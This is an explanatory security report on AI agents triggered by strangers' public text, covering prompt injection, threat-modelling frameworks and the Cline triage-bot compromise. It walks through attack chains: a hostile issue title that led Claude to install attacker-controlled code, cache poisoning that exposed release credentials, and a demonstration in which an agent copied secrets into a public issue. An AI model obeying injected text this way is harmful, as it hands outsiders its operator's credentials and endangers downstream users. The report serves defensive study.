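# Letting public untrusted text trigger autonomous AI agents

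## How a stranger's text can start an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as running commands, editing records or sending money. The most familiar agents are assistants, which act only when their user asks. Other agents run without a user's request. Their operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and gives it its powers) writes the instructions once, and an event, called the trigger, starts each run. The trigger may be a scheduled time, a colleague's edit to a file, or a stranger's bug report, social media reply, product review, support ticket or résumé. An agent triggered by a stranger works on public text, meaning text that anyone, or anyone with a free account, can put where an agent will read it.

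The stranger's post then starts the agent and becomes part of what it reads. The triage bot is a small, common example that shows how this works.

### A triage bot at work

Software projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, take bug reports and requests as "issues". In a public project, anyone with an account can normally open one. A triage bot is an agent that labels, sorts or answers new issues. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes the agents that a team inside GitHub runs on its own projects, and includes the complete file for one such bot. The file uses GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that GitHub (2026) opened as a public preview in June. A developer writes the task in ordinary English, and the system turns it into a workflow for GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs on temporary machines.

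The file begins with settings. The workflow starts when someone opens or reopens an issue and stops after five minutes. It can read issues, add one of seven labels (bug, feature, question and so on) and post a comment. About a hundred words of instructions follow the settings. The agent is supposed to find open issues without a label, read each title and body, choose a label, look into the problem in the project's code, and then write a comment that explains the label to the issue's author and outlines how someone might address the issue. The instructions in such files are usually longer. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,248 files and found a median of about 557 words of instructions.

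Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes on file names with accents. GitHub publishes the issue and fires an event. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, each workflow file lists the events that start it. When one of them occurs, GitHub runs the workflow and passes in the event's data, which for a new issue include the title and body. A machine starts without any action by a maintainer, and the workflow launches the agent with a credential, a secret key that lets software act on an account. Here the credential is a temporary key to that one project, with the permissions set in the workflow file.

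A stranger's text can reach the model by two routes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the issue labeller of OpenAI's own Codex project, where the workflow pasted the issue's title and body into the prompt beside the maintainers' instructions. GitHub Next's bot starts with only its instructions and fetches the issue through a tool, which adds the text to the prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend fetching as the safer pattern, but the model receives the stranger's text either way. Because GitHub Next's bot requests every unlabelled issue, a run that one person starts may also take in text from several others.

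GitHub's default filter shows an agent in a public project only text from people the project already trusts. This defeats the purpose of a triage bot, which is meant to sort reports from outsiders. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of execution logs, reproduces a run in which the filter withheld the issue from a triage agent, so the agent could only report that it had not done the job. Operators of triage bots therefore loosen the setting. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the agent can see issues from first-time contributors, and GitHub Next names public triage as one of the rare cases for switching off an earlier version of the restriction.

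A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the program around the model carries out the request with the workflow's credential. In GitHub Next's bot, the agent reads and searches directly but only proposes the label and comment, which the system checks against the permitted outputs before applying them. In the Codex labeller, a second job took the model's reply and ran the command to edit the issue. Other operators give the agent much more power. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that hold a credential with write access to the project and can run shell commands on the machine. Attacks on agents with such powers can cause damage beyond the issue page. In the Cline compromise of February 2026, an attack that began with an issue led to an unauthorised software release.

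A few minutes after posting, the stranger sees a label and a reply. The reply does not normally trigger the bot again, because GitHub ignores most events that a workflow causes with its built-in credential. If the operator uses a personal credential instead, the reply can trigger the bot again.

### Four kinds of trigger

The new issue is a platform event, which is something that happens on a site and that the site reports to the agent's software. Platform events also start Google's agent for GitHub, which Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* describes as a background worker triggered by new issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

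A mention is a more deliberate trigger, because someone writes the agent's name in a post. On the social network X, for example, a user can tag a bot's account and the bot replies in the thread. Anthropic supplies a GitHub workflow in which its model Claude responds when someone writes @claude in an issue or pull request, although access settings determine whose mentions trigger a response. The person who tags a bot also chooses which conversation it joins, and that conversation may contain text by other people.

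An agent on a timer starts at set intervals, not in response to a post, and reads whatever has arrived. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs permanently on its owner's machine, has a scheduler that fires every 30 minutes by default. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how owners connect it to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. At each check, the agent downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, looking through the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. An outsider can reach such an agent by leaving text in the feed and waiting. A workflow that runs on a timer can therefore still be open to strangers. Wang and colleagues found that text from outsiders' issues reached the prompt of one of Google's own example workflows, which ran on a schedule. Google has since fixed the flaw.

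An intake queue collects submissions that the operator has invited, such as résumés, reviews or support tickets, and the agent processes them one by one or in batches. For example, a recruiter's system may use a model to score each résumé against a job description. The operator may control when the agent runs, but cannot close the queue to strangers because its purpose is to collect their submissions.

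### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that steers an agent away from its operator's task when the agent reads it. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a résumé telling the AI system to approve it for interview, and the model treats the sentence as an order. Researchers call this form "indirect" because its author has no access to the AI system and only writes text that the system later processes.

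The comparison with SQL injection in the post's title shows why the problem is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, a visitor types a database command into a web form and careless software executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It receives one sequence of tokens, the units into which software divides text, and predicts the next one. For the triage bot, that sequence contains the operator's instructions and, later, the stranger's issue. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

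Developers use special markers to label where the user's words and a tool's output begin in the sequence, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They trained small classifiers to detect from that activity which label surrounds a piece of text, using identical passages under every label so that the classifiers could not rely on style. When they then put text that sounded like a user's request under the tool output label, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's, so style had outweighed the label. If an issue reads like a message from the project's maintainer, the model may therefore give it some of the maintainer's authority.

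Only 9.4% of the 288 workflow files that Khelifi and colleagues labelled by hand contain any instruction about prompt injection. That figure understates the protection in place, because the researchers read the English instructions but not the settings, which can limit tools and outputs. It is also unclear how much such instructions would help. A warning to ignore injected orders is more text in the same sequence as the orders themselves, and Wang and colleagues do not count such a warning as a safeguard.

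### Nobody at the keyboard

An assistant that reads a web page for its user has the same weakness, but the user chooses the page and when to read it, sees the answer, and can stop if something looks odd. The author of a hostile page has to wait for a user to send the assistant there, while the author of text sent to a triage bot starts the bot by submitting it.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, distinguish a project's introductory page from its issues by who writes the text and whose agent reads it. The project's maintainers write the introductory page and visitors' agents read it, so a maintainer who plants an attack there is attacking their own users. But any account holder can write an issue, and the maintainers' agent reads it, often with the maintainers' privileges.

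The agent can run without anyone watching. Maintainers can inspect the label, the comment and the log afterwards, but by then the agent has acted. Even a maintainer who opens the issue at once may miss the cause, because GitHub does not display some text, such as HTML comments, that an agent receives when it fetches the raw text.

The outsider also chooses when to act, such as on a holiday weekend, and in a public project can first read the workflow file to learn the bot's instructions and tools. The outsider can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, but the outsider can change the wording between attempts and see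 from the bot's public replies how each version fared. A new attempt doesn't always require a new issue. GitHub Next's bot also starts when an issue is reopened, and a workflow that responds to comments can run again when their author edits them, unless the operator has limited it to new comments.

### Why operators build them, and how many exist

The most obvious reason to let public text start an agent is the volume of submissions. Nakibly and Babo collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests created on GitHub between June and September 2026, or roughly 780,000 a day. Google built its triage workflow for its own use after the release of its coding agent, Gemini CLI, brought in a flood of requests. "We were receiving so many ideas and contributions," Ryan Salva, a senior director of product at Google, told reporters, according to TechTarget.

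In GitHub's launch announcement, James Hoare, a technology chief at the retailer Marks & Spencer, says developers used to lose hours in every work cycle to triage and similar chores that agents now finish in minutes. This is a customer's endorsement in a vendor's publicity and includes no measurements, but it is plausible that agents save time. Runs are also cheap enough to automate. Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reports that, with default settings, a run in an early preview of the system typically used two "premium requests", GitHub's billing unit for AI use. The operator pays for these no matter who started the run.

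Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Khelifi and colleagues also verified 25,014 workflow files for GitHub's own system, in 5,051 projects, for their log collection.

A workflow file that refers to one of these products may not let strangers start it, and may not run at all. Of the 25,014 workflows, 6,040 left usable logs in the 90 days to late September 2026. A timer started 79% of those at least once, a new or changed issue started 5%, and a comment started 3%. The workflows started by comments produced a tenth of all the logs, so a small number of them run very often.

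Many operators also limit who can start an agent. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) found 9,265 agent workflows in place in October 2026 across active projects with at least 300 recorded changes. They classed about a third as triage. Among workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% restrict which accounts may do so, though the researchers inferred this from the workflow files and do not present it as a security verdict.

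In the spring, Wang and colleagues found a smaller share of workflows guarded. Of the 13,392 workflows they examined, 881 had a path by which an outsider's text could flow into a model's prompt and on to some action, and only 362 of those (41%) had an effective guard. They checked the rest by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. Differences between the two samples probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues set no minimum project size, and they calculated the guarded share only among workflows with a dangerous path. Also, 393 of the 496 exploitable workflows used a simple component that sends text to a model and has no built-in check on who is asking. The model in those workflows has no tools of its own, and an ordinary script acts on its answer.

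Any stranger can start and steer a small share of the tens of thousands of agent workflows on GitHub, but that share still includes hundreds of projects. All these counts depend on GitHub workflow files being publicly visible. Résumé screeners and support agents run inside companies, so a code search can't find them.

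## What threat modelling predicts before any attack

Threat modelling means working out how someone could misuse a system, before anyone has tried. For an agent that public text can trigger, most of the work is answering five questions: who can write to the agent, what it reads, what it holds, what it can change, and where its output goes next.

The attacker in a threat model can be quite weak. Isbarov and colleagues assume a stranger who can only submit material through public pages and cannot change a project's main code, read its secrets or log in as an administrator. The stranger can do anything more only through the agent.

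The table below answers the five questions for two triage bots. The narrow bot, from GitHub Next, can only label and comment. The broad bot does the same job with the greater powers some operators grant.

| Question | Narrow bot: labels and comments | Broad bot: shell commands and write access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it? | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| What does it read? | The operator's instructions, every unlabelled issue, the project's code | The same, plus files on the machine and the output of its own commands |
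| What does it hold? | A temporary credential for one project | A credential that can change the project, plus any other secrets on the machine |
| What can it change? | One of seven labels, and a comment under the bot's name | Code, issues and anything else its commands can reach |
| Where does its output go next? | To the issue page, where people and other agents read it | Also into code that other people may install |

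Both bots read the same strangers' text, so with the same model they are about equally easy to mislead, but they differ in the damage an attacker could do. David C suggests assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the agent's tools, and then asking what the worst result would be. With the narrow bot, a stranger could mislabel issues and post comments in the bot's name. A maintainer can correct a label in seconds, but a comment is more of a problem because readers may trust a link or suggested fix from the project's own bot. With the broad bot, a stranger could change the project's software.

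Operators can easily overlook where the triage bot's output goes next. Suppose a second agent writes code for labelled issues and relies on the bot's summary of each. The stranger's words then reach the second agent as the project's own notes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that when one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted one can affect both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, notes that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each permitted. In this example, the triage bot is allowed to comment and the coding agent is allowed to read comments, so checking either permission alone would find nothing wrong.

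### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's short 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. When the compiler tried to open it, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

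Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy is the "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it just by supplying its name.

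A triage bot is in a similar position to the compiler because it uses the operator's credential to act on material from a stranger. The agencies' guidance describes the same pattern in agents and adds that the logs record the misuse under the trusted agent's identity, so they look legitimate and investigators notice later.

Hardy's remedy only partly works for an agent. A compiler's programmer can specify which authority applies to each output. When a language model requests a label, there is no reliable record of whether the operator's instructions or the stranger's issue led to the request. The software around the model can still limit the damage, for example by giving the model access only to the issue that started the run.

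David C also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid even the narrow bot, since a stranger can comment on a public issue but normally can't label it. That is stricter than most projects need, because a wrong label does little harm. But it is still useful to list everything the agent can do that the stranger cannot, since that is what an attacker stands to gain.

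### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) proposed a test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. A stranger's text can then direct the agent to find the data and send it away. Even loading an image from the web counts as external communication, because the requested address can contain stolen information. One of Willison's examples is a GitHub connector that met all three conditions by itself, because it let an agent read public issues, look inside private projects and open pull requests.

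Willison advises avoiding the lethal trifecta altogether, because a filter would have to recognise unlimited phrasings of an attack. In a September 2025 post, he adds that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three parts to remove (*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. It lists three properties:

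- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session (a run in which the model keeps the same text in view) until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

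Meta illustrates the rule with a spam message containing instructions for an email assistant to forward its owner's private mail. The operator can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, B by running it without access to real private data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Any one of these changes blocks the attack, which needs hostile text, access to private data, and a way to send that data out.

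B and C are broader than Willison's equivalents. B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and C includes any change of state, such as a payment or a deletion, so the rule covers damage as well as theft. An agent that strangers can trigger has property A by design, so its operator has to give up B, give up C, or add supervision.

### Applying the tests to three agents

The test results differ between agents, so it helps to try the tests on more than the triage bot. The simplest résumé screener has no tools. It reads a résumé and a job description and returns a score to the recruiter. A wallet bot is an agent on a social network that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. People can address it by mentioning it in a post.

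| Agent | What a stranger could gain from a confused deputy | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow triage bot | Labels, and comments in the bot's name | Incomplete: no private data | A and C, so allowed |
| Broad triage bot | Control over the project's code | Complete | A, B and C, so it needs supervision |
| Résumé screener | A better score | Incomplete: no outside channel | A and B, so allowed |
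| Wallet bot | The operator's money | Possibly incomplete: it may see no private data | A, B and C, so it needs supervision |

The narrow bot's result depends on its credential. If the operator replaces the temporary credential with a personal one that also opens private projects, and the agent can read them, the bot gains access to private data, which completes the trifecta.

The two tests can give different results for the wallet bot. Balances on most blockchains are public, and the payment tool can keep the wallet's key hidden from the model, so the agent may have no private data to leak. A stranger could still persuade it to send the money. Willison offers the trifecta only as a test for data theft, so an operator who used it as a general safety test would miss this risk. Under Meta's rule, the wallet is a sensitive system and a payment is a change of state, so the bot should not pay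 anyone without supervision.

The résumé screener passes both tests, yet an applicant can write text that raises their score without making the screener misuse a tool. This is judgement manipulation, which means changing an agent's verdict, ranking or review. Taking away powers can't prevent it, because the screener has none to remove and its job is to read what the applicant wrote. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, and gives misinformation in the agent's response as an example. But the consequence for applicants isn't low if a recruiter reads only the twenty highest-scoring résumés out of a thousand, because the score then decides whose application a person sees.

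The confused deputy idea covers the screener if the operator counts its verdict as a power, and the same applies to the triage bot's labels. GitHub Next's bot reads every unlabelled issue in one run, so text in one issue might affect how it labels someone else's report of a serious bug.

Two other gaps matter for agents that strangers can start. The first is that Meta applies its rule to each session separately. In the earlier example, the triage bot and the coding agent could each satisfy the rule while the stranger's text passed from the bot to the agent, unless the operator treated the bot's summary as untrustworthy input. The second gap is cost. The agencies' guidance describes "sponge" attacks, which use up a system's computing power or its paid model calls. A stranger may not need prompt injection to run up an operator's bill, since each new issue can start another run.

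These agents are also hard to supervise. Meta expects its rule to be difficult to apply to "a background process where human-in-the-loop is disruptive or ineffective". Many agents triggered by public text fit that description, since operators often build them so that a person doesn't have to handle every submission.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Public access also changes how an operator should read a low attack success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 500 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The chance passes one half at the 139th attempt. Suppose better training cuts *p* to 0.05%. The chance over 500 attempts falls to 22%, but 5,000 attempts bring it back to 92%. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *n*, so a tenfold drop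 in *p* offsets only a tenfold increase in attempts.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real attempts can break these assumptions, and the formula can then overstate the attacker's chance. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs gave the same outcome. Five runs are too few to reveal a rare success, but they suggest that repeating a text may add little. In an extreme case, one text in 200 always works and the others never do. A text picked at random then has a 0.5% chance of working, even if the attacker posts it 500 times. The operator may also notice and block the attacker before the 500th attempt. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their text.

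The formula is too optimistic when an attacker learns from failure. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a model to attack the company's own browser agent. The attacking model drafts a text, gets a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the text several times before choosing a final version. Training on its earlier successes and failures also improves it. Outsiders don't have the same access to the agent's reasoning, but an outsider who knows a triage bot's public workflow file and which commercial model it uses can build a copy and practise on that. The operator might then see only one attempt after hundreds of private ones. A text that works on one project may also work on others that use the same bot.

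The 92% shows why a success rate that sounds negligible for one attempt may be unacceptable when anyone can keep trying, though for these reasons it is not a forecast for any particular bot.

### Can anyone remove the weakness?

David C doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. In his view, training a model to prioritise instructions, marking some passages as data and searching for suspicious text all leave the cause in place. He concludes that operators must manage a lasting risk, and that language models may be a poor fit for systems that can't tolerate it. He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

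This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee, but a weaker one for expecting attacks to succeed often, since a model with no built-in separation could still learn to ignore nearly every injected instruction. AI companies are counting on that. OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people, but expects repeated rounds of attack and retraining to keep reducing the risk. The disagreement is mostly about whether the remaining risk will become small enough for operators to give agents dangerous powers.

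Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which automated checks review the coding agent's actions. An outside firm tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in that mode. The article says that the mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Two Anthropic employees made stronger claims in the summer of 2026. Cat Wu said of the coding agent, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and after the company published the test results, her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

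No successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be high enough to matter for a public bot. Even if all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on that rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 0.4%. At that rate, 500 attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. If the ten repeats of each scenario always came out the same way, there were only 72 independent tests, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. The true rate on such attacks may be far below these limits. The firm had also developed its attacks against an older model, so the test did not measure how well the newer models would resist attackers who adapted to them.

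Willison commented on the announcement in a piece also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He would like Anthropic to be right but wants more independent confirmation, and he still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Nineteen days later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack on the same mode. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time.

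That report illustrates Willison's main objection to success rates. An average over a fixed set of attacks describes how the agent handles those attacks, but an attacker looks for one outside the set that works. Willison wrote in 2025 that "99% is a failing grade" in application security. OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests a possible reply, which is that human employees also fall for tricks and companies manage this by limiting what one employee can do. But a clerk would become suspicious if a stranger tried hundreds of versions of a story, while a triage bot may start every run with no memory of the last one. Thousands of projects may also use the same model, so a trick that works against one bot could work against the others, which isn't necessarily true of clerks.

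Official advice has stayed cautious. In their May 2026 guidance, the agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In August the centre urged operators to isolate agents from other systems, oversee them and tightly control their access, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

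How much the dispute matters depends on the agent. A 0.1% attack success rate might be acceptable for the narrow triage bot, whose mistakes a maintainer can mostly undo, but it would be reckless to accept that rate for a wallet bot that can send its whole balance in one irreversible payment. A résumé screener has no dangerous powers to remove, so its operator has to rely on the model's resistance or on people checking its scores.

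### What the analysis leaves unknown

A threat model depends on an accurate list of what the agent can access, and operators can get that list wrong. Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows and found that a standard setup step could leave a project's credential in a file on the machine, where an agent with shell access could read it. An operator who read only the bot's instructions would probably not have known the credential was there.

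Even a complete list doesn't show how often attacks happen. The table for the broad triage bot would be the same whether the project received hostile issues every day or had never received one. It also gives no value for *p*, which depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the software around the agent. Estimating attack frequency and *p* requires records of real attacks, counts of hostile text in public places, and experiments.

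## Incidents and demonstrations in software repositories

Most of the well-known cases on GitHub are demonstrations, in which researchers test an attack on a copy of a project or report a flaw to its owner, without harming users. In the Cline compromise of February 2026, however, users received software that Cline's developers had not authorised.

### Cline's triage bot

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage bot to their GitHub project. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who describes the bot in *Clinejection* (2026), found a weakness in it within days.

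Cline's bot ran whenever anyone opened a GitHub issue, and the workflow pasted the issue's title straight into the prompt. The bot used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Anthropic's software for GitHub normally ignores accounts that lack write access to the project. Cline's maintainers had switched off that check, which would have stopped the bot from answering the public.

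They had taken the sensible precaution of limiting the permissions of the bot's GitHub credential. The only valuable secret the bot could reach directly was the key to which its use of Claude was billed. Judging only by the bot's own permissions, a successful attacker might have seemed able to do little more than run up a bill.

Khan tried an attack on a copy of the project, using his own key. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing triage. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's project but led to code that Khan controlled. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that this works because GitHub lets people reach the contents of a fork (someone else's copy of a project) through the original project's address. Installing a package can automatically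 run a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first. Claude installed the package in all of Khan's tests, though he does not say how many he ran.

### From the bot to the release credentials

At this point an attacker would control a temporary machine with few privileges. They could reach Cline's users from there through a build cache, where workflows save files so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. Workflows on a GitHub project's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, even those that don't need it.

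Cline also had a nightly release workflow that automatically published a test version of the software. This workflow held the publishing credentials and, to save time, loaded its libraries from the shared cache. The triage bot had no permission to publish, but it could write to that cache, and the release workflow trusted the files there.

A workflow with the bot's permissions can't overwrite or delete an existing cache entry, but GitHub itself deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows past a size limit. It did this once a day until November 2025 and has done it immediately since then. An attacker could therefore flood the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the real libraries, and save altered ones under the same names, all within a single run of the bot. The nightly job, which held the publishing credentials, would then load the altered libraries at about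 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code.

Khan found that those credentials, though meant for nightly test versions, also put ordinary users at risk. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension issue credentials per publisher, not per product, so the nightly credentials also worked for the main extension. On npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for its nightly and ordinary releases.

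One of the threat-model questions listed earlier was where an agent's output goes next. For this bot, the obvious answers were the issue page and perhaps the project's code. The cache was another, but it is easy to miss because nobody had told the bot to use it.

### Six weeks of reports, then a release

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed again on 7 February. The only reply was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's maintainers removed the bot within about half an hour. They also stopped the release workflows from using the cache and began replacing the credentials that an attacker might have stolen.

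The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and for one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had now replaced all its publishing credentials. It said it had also checked every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found nothing unauthorised. It told Khan that users did not need to do anything.

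Khan had suggested that Cline's replacement of its credentials might be incomplete. Cline later confirmed this in a letter, which Khan reproduces, admitting that on 9 February it had deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used that credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., and seven minutes later marked the unauthorised one as deprecated, which warns people not to use it.

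*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged version 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after it appeared, so the release could have been stopped sooner. Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated workflow with a verifiable record of their origin, but this one came from a user account and had no such record. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026), Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs infers from the package's public records that Cline had set up short-lived credentials for publishing but had never disabled its older, long-lived ones.

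### How much harm the release did

Installing version 2.3.0 of Cline also installed the agent OpenClaw, according to Cline's security advisory (*GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* in the vulnerability database OSV, 2026). Cline's program was otherwise identical to the previous version, and the editor extensions were unaffected. The advisory's severity rating is "low".

Security companies disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install without consent, because it runs in the background with broad access to the machine and could let an attacker keep that access. Plate thinks the attack has "more the character of a prank", and points out that the unauthorised release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Plate's point matters more for assessing what happened on 17 February, because Likhith's warning mostly concerns what OpenClaw can do once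 it is running.

The usual figure for the number of people affected, about 4,000, is StepSecurity's count of downloads, not machines. Automated build systems and companies that scan for malware download the same packages repeatedly. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package over the thirty days to 17 February, or about 14,000 a day, so an ordinary eight-hour period would have around 4,650. The figure of 4,000 is therefore consistent with normal traffic and is little evidence of how many developers ended up with OpenClaw. Separately, Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), which is some evidence that real machines installed it.

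An attacker could have done far more damage with the same access. Cline had announced five million installations, and many editors update extensions automatically. Someone with the marketplace credentials could have sent those users a version that stole passwords and source code. Cline's audit found no sign that anyone had done this.

### Did the attacker come in through the bot?

Cline's advisory attributes the release to a "compromised" credential but doesn't explain how anyone obtained it. Before he published, Khan had noticed that several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a rare way that is typical of a tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded that someone had probably tampered with the cache and called the triage bot "the most obvious path", but he was not sure that the intruder had started there.

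After the unauthorised release, Michael Bargury, another security researcher, looked for the attack's first step. He searched a public archive of GitHub activity using Raptor, an investigation tool built on Anthropic's coding agent, and recovered an issue that was no longer on GitHub. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had copied Cline's project at 03:39 UTC on 28 January. Twelve minutes later it opened the issue with a hostile title, and about five minutes after that it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

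The hostile title closely followed the one Khan had used in his tests. He ran those tests in a public copy of the project, so anyone watching his accounts could have read them weeks before he disclosed the flaw. Bargury thinks the attacker learned of the flaw this way. He also found that the attacker's account had probed a test project owned by the software company New Relic just before it targeted Cline. He suspects the attacker was a bug bounty hunter (someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward) who wanted to prove a point.

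In his first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), Bargury called the entry route confirmed. His fuller report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), expresses "high confidence" that the owner of this account stole the credential and published the release. But the security company SafeDep writes in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of the theft, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" exploited the bot. The Hacker News and Snyk present the chain as fact. A later article, trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, does too, but it relies on The Hacker News and so adds no evidence of its own.

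The recovered issue is strong evidence that someone attacked the bot twelve days before Khan's disclosure. It can't establish that Claude obeyed, that the cache failures a few days later had the same cause, or that the same person published version 2.3.0 three weeks after opening the issue. Bargury could not recover the script that the attack would have run. The bot was probably still the route, though this has not been confirmed. The dates and the copied wording are consistent, the cache failures occurred where Khan's analysis predicted them, and none of these accounts proposes another route.

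If the attacker did get in this way, removing the bot on 9 February was too late to prevent the theft, and only replacing the right credential could have stopped the release.

### Demonstrations against other agents

Cline's maintainers set up their bot weeks after a public warning about the same combination of settings. In December 2025 the security company Aikido published *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's research on workflows that paste strangers' text into a prompt and give the model access to secrets. His main example was Google's triage workflow for Gemini CLI. Its agent could only run commands that printed text or viewed, edited or commented on issues, but the workflow also held a key for Google's model and a GitHub credential. In Daelman's test, instructions inside a bug report led the agent to copy both secrets into the issue's text, which anyone could have read in the public repository.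 He ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, so no real secret leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report.

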